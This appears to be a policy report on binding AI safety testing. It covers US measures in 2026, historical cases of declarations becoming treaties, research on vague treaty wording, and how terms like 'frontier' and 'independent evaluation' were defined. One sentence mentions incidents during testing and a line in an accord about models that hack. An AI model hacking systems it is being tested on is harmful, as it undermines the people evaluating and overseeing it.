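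Competition with China shaped the Trump administration's general dislike of regulation, and it limits cooperation abroad. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the rivalry was just as intense under Biden, who imposed a reporting duty, and in the spring of 2026, when the White House considered mandatory review, so it can't explain the changes in policy. It probably affected Britain indirectly, through the wish to stay close to Washington.

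The form of the American measures clearly shows industry influence. The largest companies attended the August briefing and signed the September accord, and smaller ones complained of being shut out. It is harder to argue that the industry as a whole blocked a binding federal duty, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly proposed one. Their proposals also served their own interests, since OpenAI's would have overridden the state laws, and large companies can absorb the cost of compulsory tests more easily than new rivals can. But in the summer of 2026 the federal government was asking less of developers than OpenAI and Anthropic said they would accept.

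The capability shock is the best-supported explanation for the renewed testing. Mythos came in April, new agreements in May and the order in June, and officials cited models like Mythos as the reason for their actions. CSIS also links the change to Mythos. The incidents during testing that summer seem to have had a similar effect on the September accord, which included a line about models that hack. Both shocks led the White House to act within months, but it kept the resulting measures voluntary, except for the export directive, for which it already had a law.

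## What made earlier non-binding texts turn into binding law?

The oldest of the AI declarations dates from 2019, so none has had long to turn into a treaty. Non-binding texts on chemicals, nuclear accidents, sea pollution and personal data are decades old, and governments later adopted binding rules in each of these fields. The time from the first text to a treaty in force ranged from under two years to nearly twenty.

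### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s, a country importing a pesticide often could not tell that the exporter's government had banned it. Two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), responded with a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985 and voluntary guidelines on chemicals in 1987. In 1989 they added a procedure called prior informed consent to both. Governments reported their bans, the UN bodies circulated the information, and each importing country decided whether to keep importing the chemical.

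Under the voluntary FAO code, exporting governments "should" take "appropriate measures, within their authority and legislative competence" to prevent exports that an importing country had refused. A government with no power to stop such exports could arguably do nothing and still follow the code.

Hough writes that the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a chemical plant in India leaked poisonous gas, inspired the code, but it is a poor explanation for the Rotterdam Convention, which came fourteen years later. According to the convention's official history, officials at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a binding version by 2000. Hough also credits campaigners and the chemical industry, which came to accept a binding procedure in the early 1990s. Negotiators started in March 1996 and finished in two years. Governments adopted the convention in September 1998, and it took effect in February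 2004.

The Council of the European Communities implemented the consent procedure in *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2455/92* (1992), six years before the treaty. A later European Union regulation describes the 1992 law as applying the procedure "on a mandatory basis".

The treaty text, in the edition from the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat (2014), replaced "should" with "shall" and added deadlines:

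- A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the secretariat within 90 days.
- An importing country has nine months to respond once the secretariat sends out guidance on a listed chemical.
- Exporting governments must make sure that their exporters comply within six months of hearing about an importing country's decision.
- If a country gives no decision, exporters generally can't ship the chemical there for a year, unless the country already uses it or expressly agrees.

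A new committee reviews chemicals and recommends which ones to list, but the treaty does not itself ban any of them. The treaty also reused work done under the voluntary system. Governments did not have to resubmit earlier notifications, and chemicals already in the procedure could move to the new list.

*Information in International Environmental Governance* (Krueger, 2000) found that the binding procedure had made information exchange clearer and more transparent. But the study appeared more than three years before the treaty took effect, when governments were still applying its text voluntarily. The improvement therefore probably came from more precise rules and better organisation rather than from a legal duty.

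### Nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had encouraged countries since the 1960s to agree in advance on help after a nuclear accident. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (1985), reported that in a 1982 questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries said they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone.

In May 1984, experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed when a country should warn its neighbours of a radioactive release. The IAEA's resulting *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) said only that neighbouring states "may wish to consider" making formal arrangements. Countries with such arrangements should report any actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance".

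A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, by which time monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency asked for two international agreements that took the agency's existing guidelines into account (IAEA, 1986). Experts from 62 countries drafted them within five weeks (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*). Governments adopted both on 26 September, and the one on notification took effect a month later.

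The convention, reproduced in the IAEA's *On early notification* (2019), required countries to warn each other and made the agency a channel for information. It kept the vague test from the guidelines. The summary in the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* refers to releases that "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, but gives no radiation level. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended amending the convention to cover all nuclear incidents as well as accidents. Even so, the convention now has 136 parties.

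The same agency's work on theft and sabotage moved far more slowly. It issued recommendations on protecting nuclear material in 1972, but governments didn't adopt a convention until 1979, and it didn't take effect until 1987. The recommendations covered material in use, storage and transit, while the convention's required levels of protection applied only to international transport. Since the same agency worked on both issues, the difference in speed can't be due to the agency or its staff. Chernobyl is the obvious explanation, although a duty to send a warning also costs much less than a duty to guard material.

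### The North Sea

Ministers from the countries around the North Sea first met in Bremen in 1984. Their London Declaration of 1987 set a target of cutting discharges of the most dangerous substances by an amount "of the order of 50%" between 1985 and 1995. It set a similar target for nitrogen and phosphorus in areas where these nutrients were likely to cause pollution. The targets were not legally binding, but their baseline and deadline let others judge each country's progress.

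In 1988 a toxic algal bloom spread along the Norwegian and Swedish coasts, and a virus killed thousands of seals. Both events increased public concern about the sea, though pollution did not clearly cause the epidemic. In 1991 the European Community adopted binding directives on urban waste water and on nitrates from farming. They required specific measures, such as sewage treatment, and did not include the 50% target. The waste water directive also ended the dumping of sewage sludge at sea by the end of 1998. The 1992 OSPAR Convention, which covers the wider north-east Atlantic, banned the burning of waste at sea and let its commission adopt binding decisions.

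The region had a head start in making these commitments binding because it already had binding conventions on dumping (1972) and on pollution from land (1974). The ministers supplied targets and political pressure, and existing institutions could turn the targets into law.

### Personal data

The OECD adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980, and the Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in January 1981. The two texts overlap considerably. Under the guidelines, "there should be limits to the collection of personal data", and organisations should obtain the data by lawful and fair means. Under the convention, data "shall be" obtained and processed "fairly and lawfully", and each party must put the convention's principles into national law. The convention took effect in October 1985.

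The OECD guidelines came only four months before the Council of Europe's data protection convention, too late to have produced it. Drafters worked on both at the same time, and the convention drew more directly on two non-binding Council of Europe resolutions from 1973 and 1974. National laws also came first, including Sweden's in 1973, West Germany's in 1977 and France's in 1978. Governments with such laws had reason to want a treaty, because companies could otherwise avoid those laws by processing data abroad. The United States accepted the OECD guidelines but did not join the convention, so principles similar to those that bound the convention's members stayed voluntary there.

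### A principle that stayed soft

The precautionary principle holds that governments may, or should, act against a serious environmental threat before the science is certain. Shaffer and Pollack trace its first international proclamation to the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature in 1982. The Rio Declaration repeated it in 1992, stating that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used" to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Although it used the word "shall", the declaration was not legally binding.

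Supporters hoped that the precautionary principle would become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. The United States opposed this in two World Trade Organization disputes with the EU, over hormones in meat and over genetically modified crops. The panels in both disputes declined to decide whether the principle had become customary law. In the crops case, the panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle.

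After nearly three decades of declarations, the principle still lacked general legal force when Shaffer and Pollack wrote in 2010. Narrower versions had become binding, notably in EU law and in a treaty on genetically modified organisms that the United States did not ratify. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a trend towards the principle becoming customary law.

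### Five conditions compared

| Case | Working voluntary procedure | Shock | Standing secretariat | Few key actors | Domestic law moving the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemicals | Yes | Before the voluntary code, not the treaty | Yes | No | Yes, in Europe |
| Nuclear accidents | No, only guidelines and some bilateral agreements | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| North Sea | Partly; ministers reviewed progress at conferences | Yes, after the 1987 targets | Yes | Yes | Partly |
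| Personal data | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, in Europe |
| Precautionary principle (stayed soft) | No | No | Yes, at the UN | Yes, but they disagreed | No, the EU and United States diverged |

All four successes had a standing secretariat, but so did the failure. Most international declarations come from organisations with permanent staff, so this condition does little to distinguish those that become binding from those that don't. It may still affect how quickly governments can act. The IAEA could bring experts together within weeks of Chernobyl because it already had a board, a meeting place and a draft definition of a reportable event.

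Existing domestic rules better distinguish the texts that became binding from those that did not. Several European countries had data protection laws before the convention, and the European Community had made the chemicals procedure mandatory. On nuclear accidents, the IAEA's 1986 account describes American legislation after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, other countries' work to turn technical guidance into law, and bilateral agreements between European neighbours. A government that already has a rule at home gives up little by accepting it in a treaty, and may want its competitors to face the same costs. The largest economies disagreed about what the rule on precaution should be.

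A shock seems to affect how quickly a non-binding text becomes binding more than whether it does. The chemicals and data treaties both came without an immediate disaster. Only chemicals clearly had a working voluntary procedure, which gave negotiators a tested system and a list of substances to start from. Having few key actors helped around the North Sea, but disagreement between two powerful actors was enough to block a general rule on precaution.

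### Why these cases can't prove a cause

Four of the five cases were chosen because they ended in binding law, so the features they share can't show how likely a declaration is to become binding. A fair test would start with every declaration from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many became binding under each condition. Shaffer and Pollack make a related criticism that earlier research draws too heavily on subjects where the United States and the EU agreed.

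Five cases are also too few to show which conditions mattered. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and several cases have a "partly" that another reader might code differently. The conditions overlap too, since a secretariat often runs the voluntary procedure. Domestic law may have caused both the declaration and the treaty, in which case the treaty might have come without the declaration.

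There is better evidence that the older texts shaped the wording of the later ones. The Rotterdam Convention's preamble cites the voluntary procedure, and the IAEA's board told drafters to take its guidelines into account. These records show where negotiators found their material, but not why governments decided to make it binding.

### When soft law and hard law compete

Soft law can be a step towards hard law, but Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use each to weaken the other. A country can promote a declaration that conflicts with a treaty it dislikes, or sign treaties that override a declaration it dislikes.

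Hard law can work against soft law. In the 1970s, developing countries passed UN resolutions asserting their right to decide how much compensation to pay when they nationalised foreign property. From the early 1980s, the United States signed more than forty bilateral investment treaties that gave investors much stronger protection. A powerful country can negotiate such treaties one at a time and avoid a vote it might lose, but a small country rarely has that option.

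In a dispute over trade in films, European governments used soft law to counter hard law. The United States wanted WTO rules to open foreign markets, while the EU wanted to protect its own film industry. European governments adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, then helped secure a global one in 2001 and a formal convention in 2005. The purpose was to counter existing trade law, although the sequence looks like the usual path from declaration to treaty. Only the United States and Israel opposed the convention. Shaffer and Pollack consider the convention soft law despite its treaty form, because it has no real obligations and no binding way to settle disputes.

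Rivalry between states can change both non-binding and binding law. In the dispute over genetically modified food, governments bargained harder over voluntary food standards once they saw that WTO panels might use them, and the standards body became somewhat less technical and flexible. The WTO panel avoided parts of the central dispute over scientific evidence, which left the binding rules less certain. When powerful states can't agree, they may settle for very general language, as the United States and EU did on how competition law should treat dominant companies.

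In their account, the two conditions that matter most are distributive conflict and overlap between international bodies. Distributive conflict is a dispute over whose preferred terms will prevail and who will bear the burdens, and it can be strong even when all sides want an agreement. Overlap matters because a government that loses in one body can try another that covers the same subject.

| | Little conflict over terms | Strong conflict over terms |
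|---|---|---|
| One body | Soft and hard law build on each other | Rivalry is possible, but opponents can often block new texts |
| Several overlapping bodies | They can build on each other, with some coordination problems | Rivalry is likely |

The ozone treaties and the OECD convention against bribery fit the cooperative pattern. In both cases, the first instruments were non-binding, and binding agreements followed once the United States had persuaded European governments to accept them.

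The chemicals treaty shows that competition can also begin after a text becomes binding. The treaty had 165 parties by April 2023, according to IISD's *Rotterdam Convention*. Private organisations that set voluntary farming standards had begun to use its list when deciding which pesticides to restrict. Farmers could therefore lose access to buyers because of a listing that legally required only an exchange of information. *When private governance impedes multilateralism* (Kinniburgh, Selin and colleagues, 2022) examines how such standards have affected decisions to list chemicals. PAN UK, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, reports in *The Rotterdam Convention* (2023) that a few governments hesitated to support new listings for this reason, though it calls their concerns misplaced.

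Shaffer and Pollack's theory fits this case reasonably well, because the private standards created a conflict over costs that the treaty's own terms had kept small. The theory is harder to use for prediction, because governments often hide how strongly they object until they have to accept a binding text. An observer who instead judges the level of conflict from the later rivalry will always find the theory right.

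## Does vague wording help or weaken an agreement?

Governments that disagree can often sign the same text if its wording is loose enough. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, and phrases like "as appropriate" are its most familiar form. Some research suggests that loosely worded rules last longer than detailed ones, while other work finds that governments ignore rules that aren't firm. These findings conflict partly because researchers use "vague" to mean several different things.

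### Why governments choose loose terms

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, shows how vague wording helps opposing sides sign the same agreement. The United States insisted on including patents in the trade talks that ended in 1994, but many developing countries had little to gain from stronger patents. TRIPS required members to protect patents, including those on medicines. It also let them take "appropriate measures" against patent abuse without defining "appropriate" or "abuse", so each side could interpret the agreement in its own way.

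Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer several explanations for why governments choose soft law. They define soft law as non-binding, not as vague, so applying their theory to vague wording means extending it. The extension seems reasonable because a government that breaks a vague rule can deny having broken it, which reduces the consequences of a breach much as a non-binding form does.

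In the simplest case, nobody has a reason to deviate once everyone knows the plan. For example, European and other maritime authorities use a non-binding memorandum to harmonise ship inspections, and a treaty would add little.

The "loss avoidance" explanation applies when governments may want to cheat. A company that breaks a contract usually pays damages to the other party. A government that breaks a treaty loses some of its reputation and may face retaliation, but its partner doesn't gain what the government loses. A treaty therefore prevents more breaches than a non-binding text, but each breach that still occurs does more harm to the parties as a group.

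Suppose two governments would gain a total of 100 if both kept an agreement and nothing if either broke it. After a breach, they would also lose a total of 60 if the agreement was a treaty, or 10 if it was non-binding. There is a 60% chance that both would comply whichever kind of agreement they made. The table divides the other 40% in two ways. All the numbers are invented.

| | A treaty often makes the difference | A treaty rarely makes the difference |
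|---|---|---|
| Chance that they comply only with a treaty | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of a breach under either text | 15% | 35% |
| Expected value of the treaty | 85 − 9 = 76 | 65 − 21 = 44 |
| Expected value of the non-binding text | 60 − 4 = 56 | 60 − 4 = 56 |

With these numbers, the treaty is the better choice only if its extra force has more than a 12.5% chance of securing compliance. The governments in the right-hand column choose a weak text because they expect breaches that a treaty couldn't prevent and want those breaches to do less damage, not because they plan to cheat.

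Soft law can also postpone a dispute until governments know more. Guzman and Meyer expect governments to choose soft law when they are unsure whether the current rule will suit future conditions, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and trust one country or a small group to lead any change. The leader openly departs from the old rule, and the others decide whether to follow.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 countries with non-binding rules on nuclear exports, shows how such rules can be easier to change than a binding treaty. Its rules barred civilian nuclear trade with India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. In 2005 and 2006, the United States negotiated a deal to trade with India anyway. Many members criticised the deal, but the group agreed to allow the trade in September 2008. This flexibility also carries a danger, because a country with enough influence to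 revise a rule may want to relax it.

### Two treaties on chemical weapons

Another argument for loose wording is that it can cover inventions nobody foresaw. Canfil, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares two treaties in *Convergent Flexibility* (2026) to argue that very precise rules work well until technology changes and then leave gaps.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words. It condemns using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", or anything "analogous", in war. In 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas much stronger than the older kinds. Governments around the world objected, including close American allies, even though the Protocol doesn't mention tear gas, police forces used it routinely, and the United States had not ratified the treaty.

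President Richard Nixon later wanted to join the Protocol to gain influence over new talks on chemical weapons. A 1969 review concluded that most opinion probably favoured reading the Protocol as covering tear gas. Only Australia and Portugal would openly support the narrower American reading. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, renounced the first use of tear gas in war, and the United States joined.

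The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to about 200 pages and includes lists of specific chemicals. The lists did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. In March 2018, attackers used novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Changing the lists then took more than two years. A Western proposal would have covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, while Russia tried to limit coverage of the same chemical families to seven molecules. Two months after the new lists took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that still wasn't on them.

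Canfil credits the Protocol's success to generality, not vagueness. A general word covers a broad category, while a vague word has unclear limits. In 1885, a park ban on "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the car, which appeared the next year, but a ban on "vehicles" would have covered both. Canfil expects interpreters to agree on what general words cover and to disagree about vague ones.

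To test this, Canfil asked 450 law students and legal professionals to write advice on whether a new satellite counted towards a fictional treaty's limit of 1,000 restricted satellites per country. Canfil randomly varied whether the satellite was truly novel, whether the treaty's definition was specific or imprecise, and whether the client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite.

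With the specific definition, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite but tended to allow the novel one, an effect Canfil puts at 4.8 points on a seven-point scale. With the imprecise definition, they tended to restrict both. Participants advising the inventing government did not reach significantly different conclusions, but they wrote more about credibility and less about the plain meaning of the text.

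The experiment is good evidence that lawyers can agree on how to apply loose wording to a new technology. It can't isolate the effect of vagueness, because the imprecise treaty combined two general clauses with two vague ones. The participants had also all studied at American law schools or had ties to them, and they were competing for prizes awarded partly for persuasiveness. A government's own lawyers might face much more pressure to find a loophole.

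The historical comparison is weaker. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, so the novichok attack was already a violation. The lists mainly determine what members must declare and open to inspection. Ford's order also presented the renunciation as national policy, with exceptions for saving lives, which is not the same as accepting that the Protocol banned tear gas.

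The 1993 treaty combines a general definition, which covers new weapons, with specific lists, which give inspectors something to check. The two treaties therefore don't show that a general ban succeeded where a specific one failed.

### What governments did with firm and flexible terms

The best evidence against vague wording comes from the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text on national human rights institutions. These are public bodies that monitor how a country protects rights, often by investigating complaints and advising on laws. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studied how 107 countries designed their institutions.

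Linos and Pegram looked for 22 safeguards in each institution's founding rules. The Principles recommend eight of these in firm language, including a broad mandate and a basis in law. Nine are in flexible language, which the researchers define as vague, optional or conditional. These include powers to hear individual complaints and to compel testimony. Whether a safeguard was coded as firm or flexible depended mostly on whether the Principles use "shall" or "may". The other five, such as protection against dismissal without cause, are not in the text, although some older institutions had most of them.

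Such a comparison would normally prove little, because negotiators tend to use firm words for easy promises and vague words for difficult ones. Governments might keep the firm promises only because they are easy. This selection problem affects most research on the wording of treaties.

The Paris Principles largely avoid vague wording because of how they were drafted. In 1991, fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days, most of them from human rights bodies and other organisations, not governments. Few expected to produce a text. A working group of four, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The drafters knew little about Latin American human rights ombudsmen, so safeguards typical of those offices often became optional or were left out. The UN General Assembly endorsed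 the text unchanged in 1993, without a vote.

Linos and Pegram also checked whether the firm safeguards were easier. On average, institutions older than the Principles had 63% of the firm safeguards and 64% of the flexible ones. Both kinds had caused similar controversy in Paris, and experts later rated them almost equally difficult to implement. The experts considered the firm ones somewhat more important, though the Principles may have influenced that view.

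Among institutions created after the Paris meeting, countries were not detectably more likely to adopt a safeguard that the Principles recommended flexibly than one they left out. Firm wording made a large difference, especially in authoritarian states, where the estimated chance of adopting a safeguard was 81% if the Principles recommended it firmly and 42% if they omitted it. In democracies, the figures were 73% and 60%.

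The next table compares institutions created before and after the meeting.

| Estimated chance of having a safeguard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm wording, democracies | 65% | 76% |
| Firm wording, authoritarian states | 65% | 81% |
| Flexible wording, democracies | 65% | 64% |
| Flexible wording, authoritarian states | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64% to 44% suggests that flexible wording can backfire. An authoritarian government may want international approval without a powerful watchdog at home. It can adopt everything on the firm list, leave out the rest, and still present its institution as meeting the standard. In their case studies, Linos and Pegram found politicians who cited the flexible language to justify excluding safeguards that were common in their region.

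Linos and Pegram acknowledge that this result is more tentative than the finding that flexible wording had no effect, because it compares different countries and includes only 30 authoritarian states. Another doubt is that governments in the 1990s may have been losing interest in ombudsmen for unrelated reasons, which would have made typical ombudsman powers rarer regardless of what was in the Principles.

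The omissions probably mattered in practice. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) found that formal safeguards make these bodies much more effective, even under authoritarian governments. It found the power to handle complaints, which the Paris drafters had made optional, particularly useful because it helps institutions win broad support.

### Agreements that governments never signed

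The Paris study shows the effect of firm wording once it is in a text, but it can't show whether governments would have accepted that wording if they had read it carefully. According to Linos and Pegram, observers suspect that many delegations didn't know what they were endorsing, and a proper debate and vote might have blocked the Principles.

A negotiator might have to choose between adding a vague clause to an agreement and leaving the subject out. The Paris evidence suggests that the vague clause may achieve nothing. But the study doesn't show whether a vague agreement is better than no agreement, because it compares clauses within a single text that everyone had already accepted. Studies of treaties rarely include failed negotiations, so researchers can easily underestimate what vagueness achieves by getting governments to sign.

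Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, address the question of participation more directly. They studied which countries ratified five environmental agreements between 1980 and 2018. To measure precision, they scored each agreement from 0 to 2 on six criteria:

- how specifically it identifies the substances it controls and the timetable
- numerical targets
- the means of implementation
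- reporting and review
- sanctions for non-compliance
- incentives for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases each have a total score of 10 out of 12. The Paris climate agreement scores 5, and the Vienna ozone convention and the 1992 UN climate convention score 4 each.

Kassab and Zaki found that vaguer agreements were less likely to be ratified and were associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. If this is right, vague wording does not even help attract members. Their explanation is that capable governments join partly to raise standards for everyone else. A vague agreement is easier to join, but it does less to hold others to a standard, so these governments lose a reason to take part.

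The statistics don't support such a strong conclusion. In the 2020 working paper, Kassab and Zaki measured each country's exposure to vagueness by counting an agreement's vagueness score only if the country had ratified it. They then used this measure to explain ratification, so it was partly built from the outcome it was meant to explain. One model that includes it accounts for 99% of the variation in whether countries had ratified any of the agreements, compared with 63% for a model that uses the number of existing members instead. A fit that close is more likely to come from the circular measure than from the wording of treaties.

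The link with emissions is also fragile. It is statistically significant in only one of the two models that test it, and two of the five agreements regulate chemicals that damage the ozone layer, not carbon dioxide. With only five agreements, any other difference between them could look like an effect of vagueness. The index also gives points for sanctions and incentives, so it measures an agreement's strength as well as its precision. All five agreements eventually attracted more than 190 parties.

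Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, report the same two links in the published version, using data from 1995 to 2018. Their theory is probably more useful. In their model, precise wording discourages countries from joining when their governments differ greatly in administrative capacity, or when many have little of it. It encourages them to join when most are reasonably capable. A negotiator would therefore need to know the administrative capacity of the governments involved before deciding how much vagueness to accept.

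### Vague about what?

The chemical weapons experiment and the Paris study involved loose wording in different parts of an agreement, which may explain why lawyers applied loose words strictly in one and governments ignored them in the other. In Canfil's experiment, the treaty's wording was imprecise about the object, meaning the satellites it restricted, but the limit itself was exact. The Paris Principles were clear about the object but flexible about the act, meaning what governments had to do.

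A rule can cover a broad range of weapons and still be firm about what it requires. The Geneva Protocol, for example, bans the use in war of poison gas and all "analogous" materials. A rule requiring armies to limit these materials "as appropriate" would cover just as many weapons, but critics would find it much harder to hold armies to it.

Canfil's study supports using general words for what an agreement covers, and Linos and Pegram's study supports using firm words for what it requires parties to do. Neither study compares the two, so this distinction is an inference from reading them together. Kassab and Zaki's index can't test it because it adds the specificity of the controlled substances to the specificity of the targets. Canfil's own distinction, between general and vague wording, is different because what an agreement covers can also be described vaguely. For example, parties to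 a treaty on "dangerous" satellites could disagree about which satellites it covers.

The lesson from bans may not carry over to duties to act. A government knows it mustn't use a product that a ban clearly covers, but when a duty to inspect or test clearly covers a product, someone still has to decide how much is enough. Describing products in general terms helps settle which ones a duty covers, but not what counts as fulfilling it.

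### Who decides what the words mean?

A court or agency can make vague words more precise after governments have signed. American judges did this with the Sherman Act's phrase "restraint of trade". Guzman and Meyer argue that governments sometimes plan for this to happen. Countries that want a demanding rule may be unable to persuade the rest, so they accept a vague one and create a tribunal to hear disputes about it. Each ruling binds only the parties to the case, but it changes what every country expects the rule to mean.

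A court can give vague wording a more precise meaning. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled on a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States. The UN Charter gave the court little guidance on when a country may use force to defend an ally. The court decided that the ally must first have suffered an armed attack, and that a lesser use of force was not enough. International lawyers now treat this requirement as part of the law of self-defence, although the ruling formally bound only the two countries.

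Among the founding treaties of major international organisations, those that delegate more authority also tend to have a larger share of sentences containing words like "appropriate", "necessary" or "reasonable". Governments may therefore treat precision and delegation as substitutes, either settling the details themselves or leaving them to somebody else. The correlation covers delegated authority in general, not only the power to settle disputes, and it can't show that governments chose one in place of the other.

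Vague terms in an agreement can remain unsettled even when a body exists to interpret them. WTO members can ask a panel to rule on TRIPS, and in June 2000 the United States began disputes with Argentina and Brazil over their patent laws. Both countries let their governments authorise the use of a patent without the owner's consent in some circumstances. Argentina's law treated anti-competitive practices as an abuse of patent rights, while Brazil's included failure to exploit a patent. The parties settled both disputes before a panel could decide whether either country had read TRIPS correctly.

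The HIV epidemic had made the question urgent. In the early 2000s, common treatments could cost more than $10,000 a year, which most patients in poor countries could not afford. Between 2000 and 2012, democracies where fewer patients could get treatment tended to be quicker to add the public interest as a ground for overriding patents. National legislatures, under pressure from voters, were defining the vague terms precisely. In 2001, WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health. The declaration gave these laws political support but did not define every disputed term.

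Whether the vague wording weakened the agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. Drug companies got less protection than they hoped for, but governments with opposing interests stayed in the same treaty during an epidemic. A panel ruling would have made the rules clearer, but it might have forced one side to accept an interpretation it would never have agreed to.

It is therefore plausible that having an interpreter matters, but this has not been well tested. Guzman and Meyer supply the theory, and the treaty pattern is consistent with it. That somebody must also bring a case and see it through is an inference from TRIPS. Canfil's experiment suggests that an interpreter matters less, since participants reached similar conclusions without a court. But they were interpreting a numerical limit on satellites, and lawyers would probably find it harder to agree on whether a country had taken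 "appropriate measures".

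## Did ambiguity help or block binding rules on frontier testing?

Loose wording seems to do less harm when somebody has the authority to interpret it. The summit declarations gave nobody that authority. Legislators, the drafters of the EU Code of Practice and the companies have since defined some of the declarations' terms.

### Five open terms

| Term | Who gave it content | What the content is | What remains open |
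|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier" | Biden's 2023 order, then the EU, California and New York | Computing power used in training: above 10^26 operations in the US, 10^25 in the EU | Capable models that need less computing power |
| "Safety testing" | Drafters of the EU Code | Full assessment of four risks before release, including tests with the fewest safeguards | What result counts as a pass; which tests US developers must run |
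| Severe or intolerable risk | California, New York and Illinois; companies, under the Code | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; measurable tiers that each company sets | How likely the harm must be; any shared threshold |
| Independent evaluation | Drafters of the Code; Illinois | Testers who don't depend on the developer; a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Who is qualified; whether outsiders must test models in the US |
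| "As appropriate" | Drafters of the Code | "Suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk | Its meaning in the declarations |

The numerical threshold for "frontier" models came from Biden's executive order, which set it at 10^26 computing operations two days before the Bletchley summit. CSIS reports that EU negotiators used this figure as a benchmark before choosing a lower one. Computing power is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a draft of New York's law also covered distilled models, which developers train on another model's outputs, if they cost at least $5 million. This was probably a response to R1, a cheap but capable model from DeepSeek. Legislators later removed the clause, and CSIS suggests they realised that developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. California dropped a clause requiring its Attorney General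 to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. The European Commission, by contrast, can directly extend its rules to a model below the EU threshold.

The Bletchley Declaration mentions "safety testing" without naming a test. The Code specifies the risks, the timing and the access evaluators need, but sets no pass mark. American states mostly leave the choice of tests to developers.

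The states' severe-risk thresholds define the size of a disaster but not the acceptable risk of one. California lowered its threshold from 100 deaths to 50 before passing S.B. 53, and New York and Illinois adopted the lower number. None of these laws specifies whether a developer may release a model with a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten chance of causing such a disaster. The EU counts a single death as a serious incident, but that definition determines what a company must report afterwards, not how much risk it may accept before release.

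"Independent evaluation" can mean testing a model or checking a company's procedures. CSIS counts the Illinois requirement as third-party evaluation, although the auditors there check whether a company follows its own framework. September's White House accord also allows either an "auditor or evaluator". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Within about two months, the accord's promise of outside scrutiny had a deadline and the backing of an official body, but a company might meet the deadline without letting any outsider test a model.

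The Code's definition of "appropriate" gives the EU's AI Office a basis for challenging a company. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposed "duty of care", considered by American senators, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. "Reasonable steps" is no more precise than "as appropriate", but a company would have to produce evidence when asked.

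### What loose wording made possible

Vague texts attracted signatures. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, and they seem unlikely to agree on a list of compulsory tests. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 also seems to have gained governments after its launch. Canada's copy lists six and the Dutch copy nine, probably because the declaration remains open to new signatories, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports. But governments can join easily because the text requires so little, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would accept a testing duty.

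The network of government institutes is a better example of ambiguity helping, because a dispute over thresholds in 2024 might have delayed the network or kept some countries out.

Open wording also helped in drafting the EU Code. The AI Act requires evaluation that reflects "the state of the art", and independent experts spent nine months turning this requirement into procedures. Legislators could hardly have written those procedures while they were adding rules for generative AI to an act designed before ChatGPT. But companies had a reason to take part in the drafting and follow the result because the duty was already binding and the AI Office was going to enforce it. The Code's success therefore supports leaving details out of a law, but not signing a vague declaration and waiting for someone to add them.

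California's experience, which supporters of ambiguity can also cite, shows that undemanding bills pass more easily, but not that vague ones do. The governor vetoed S.B. 1047 and signed the more modest S.B. 53. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that resembled existing industry practice became law. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found S.B. 1047 too burdensome. The two California bills differed more in how much they demanded than in how precise they were. S.B. 1047's requirement of "reasonable care", which the legislature dropped, was among the loosest phrases in either text, and S.B. 53 has exact figures for revenue, deaths and reporting deadlines.

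### How loose wording got in the way

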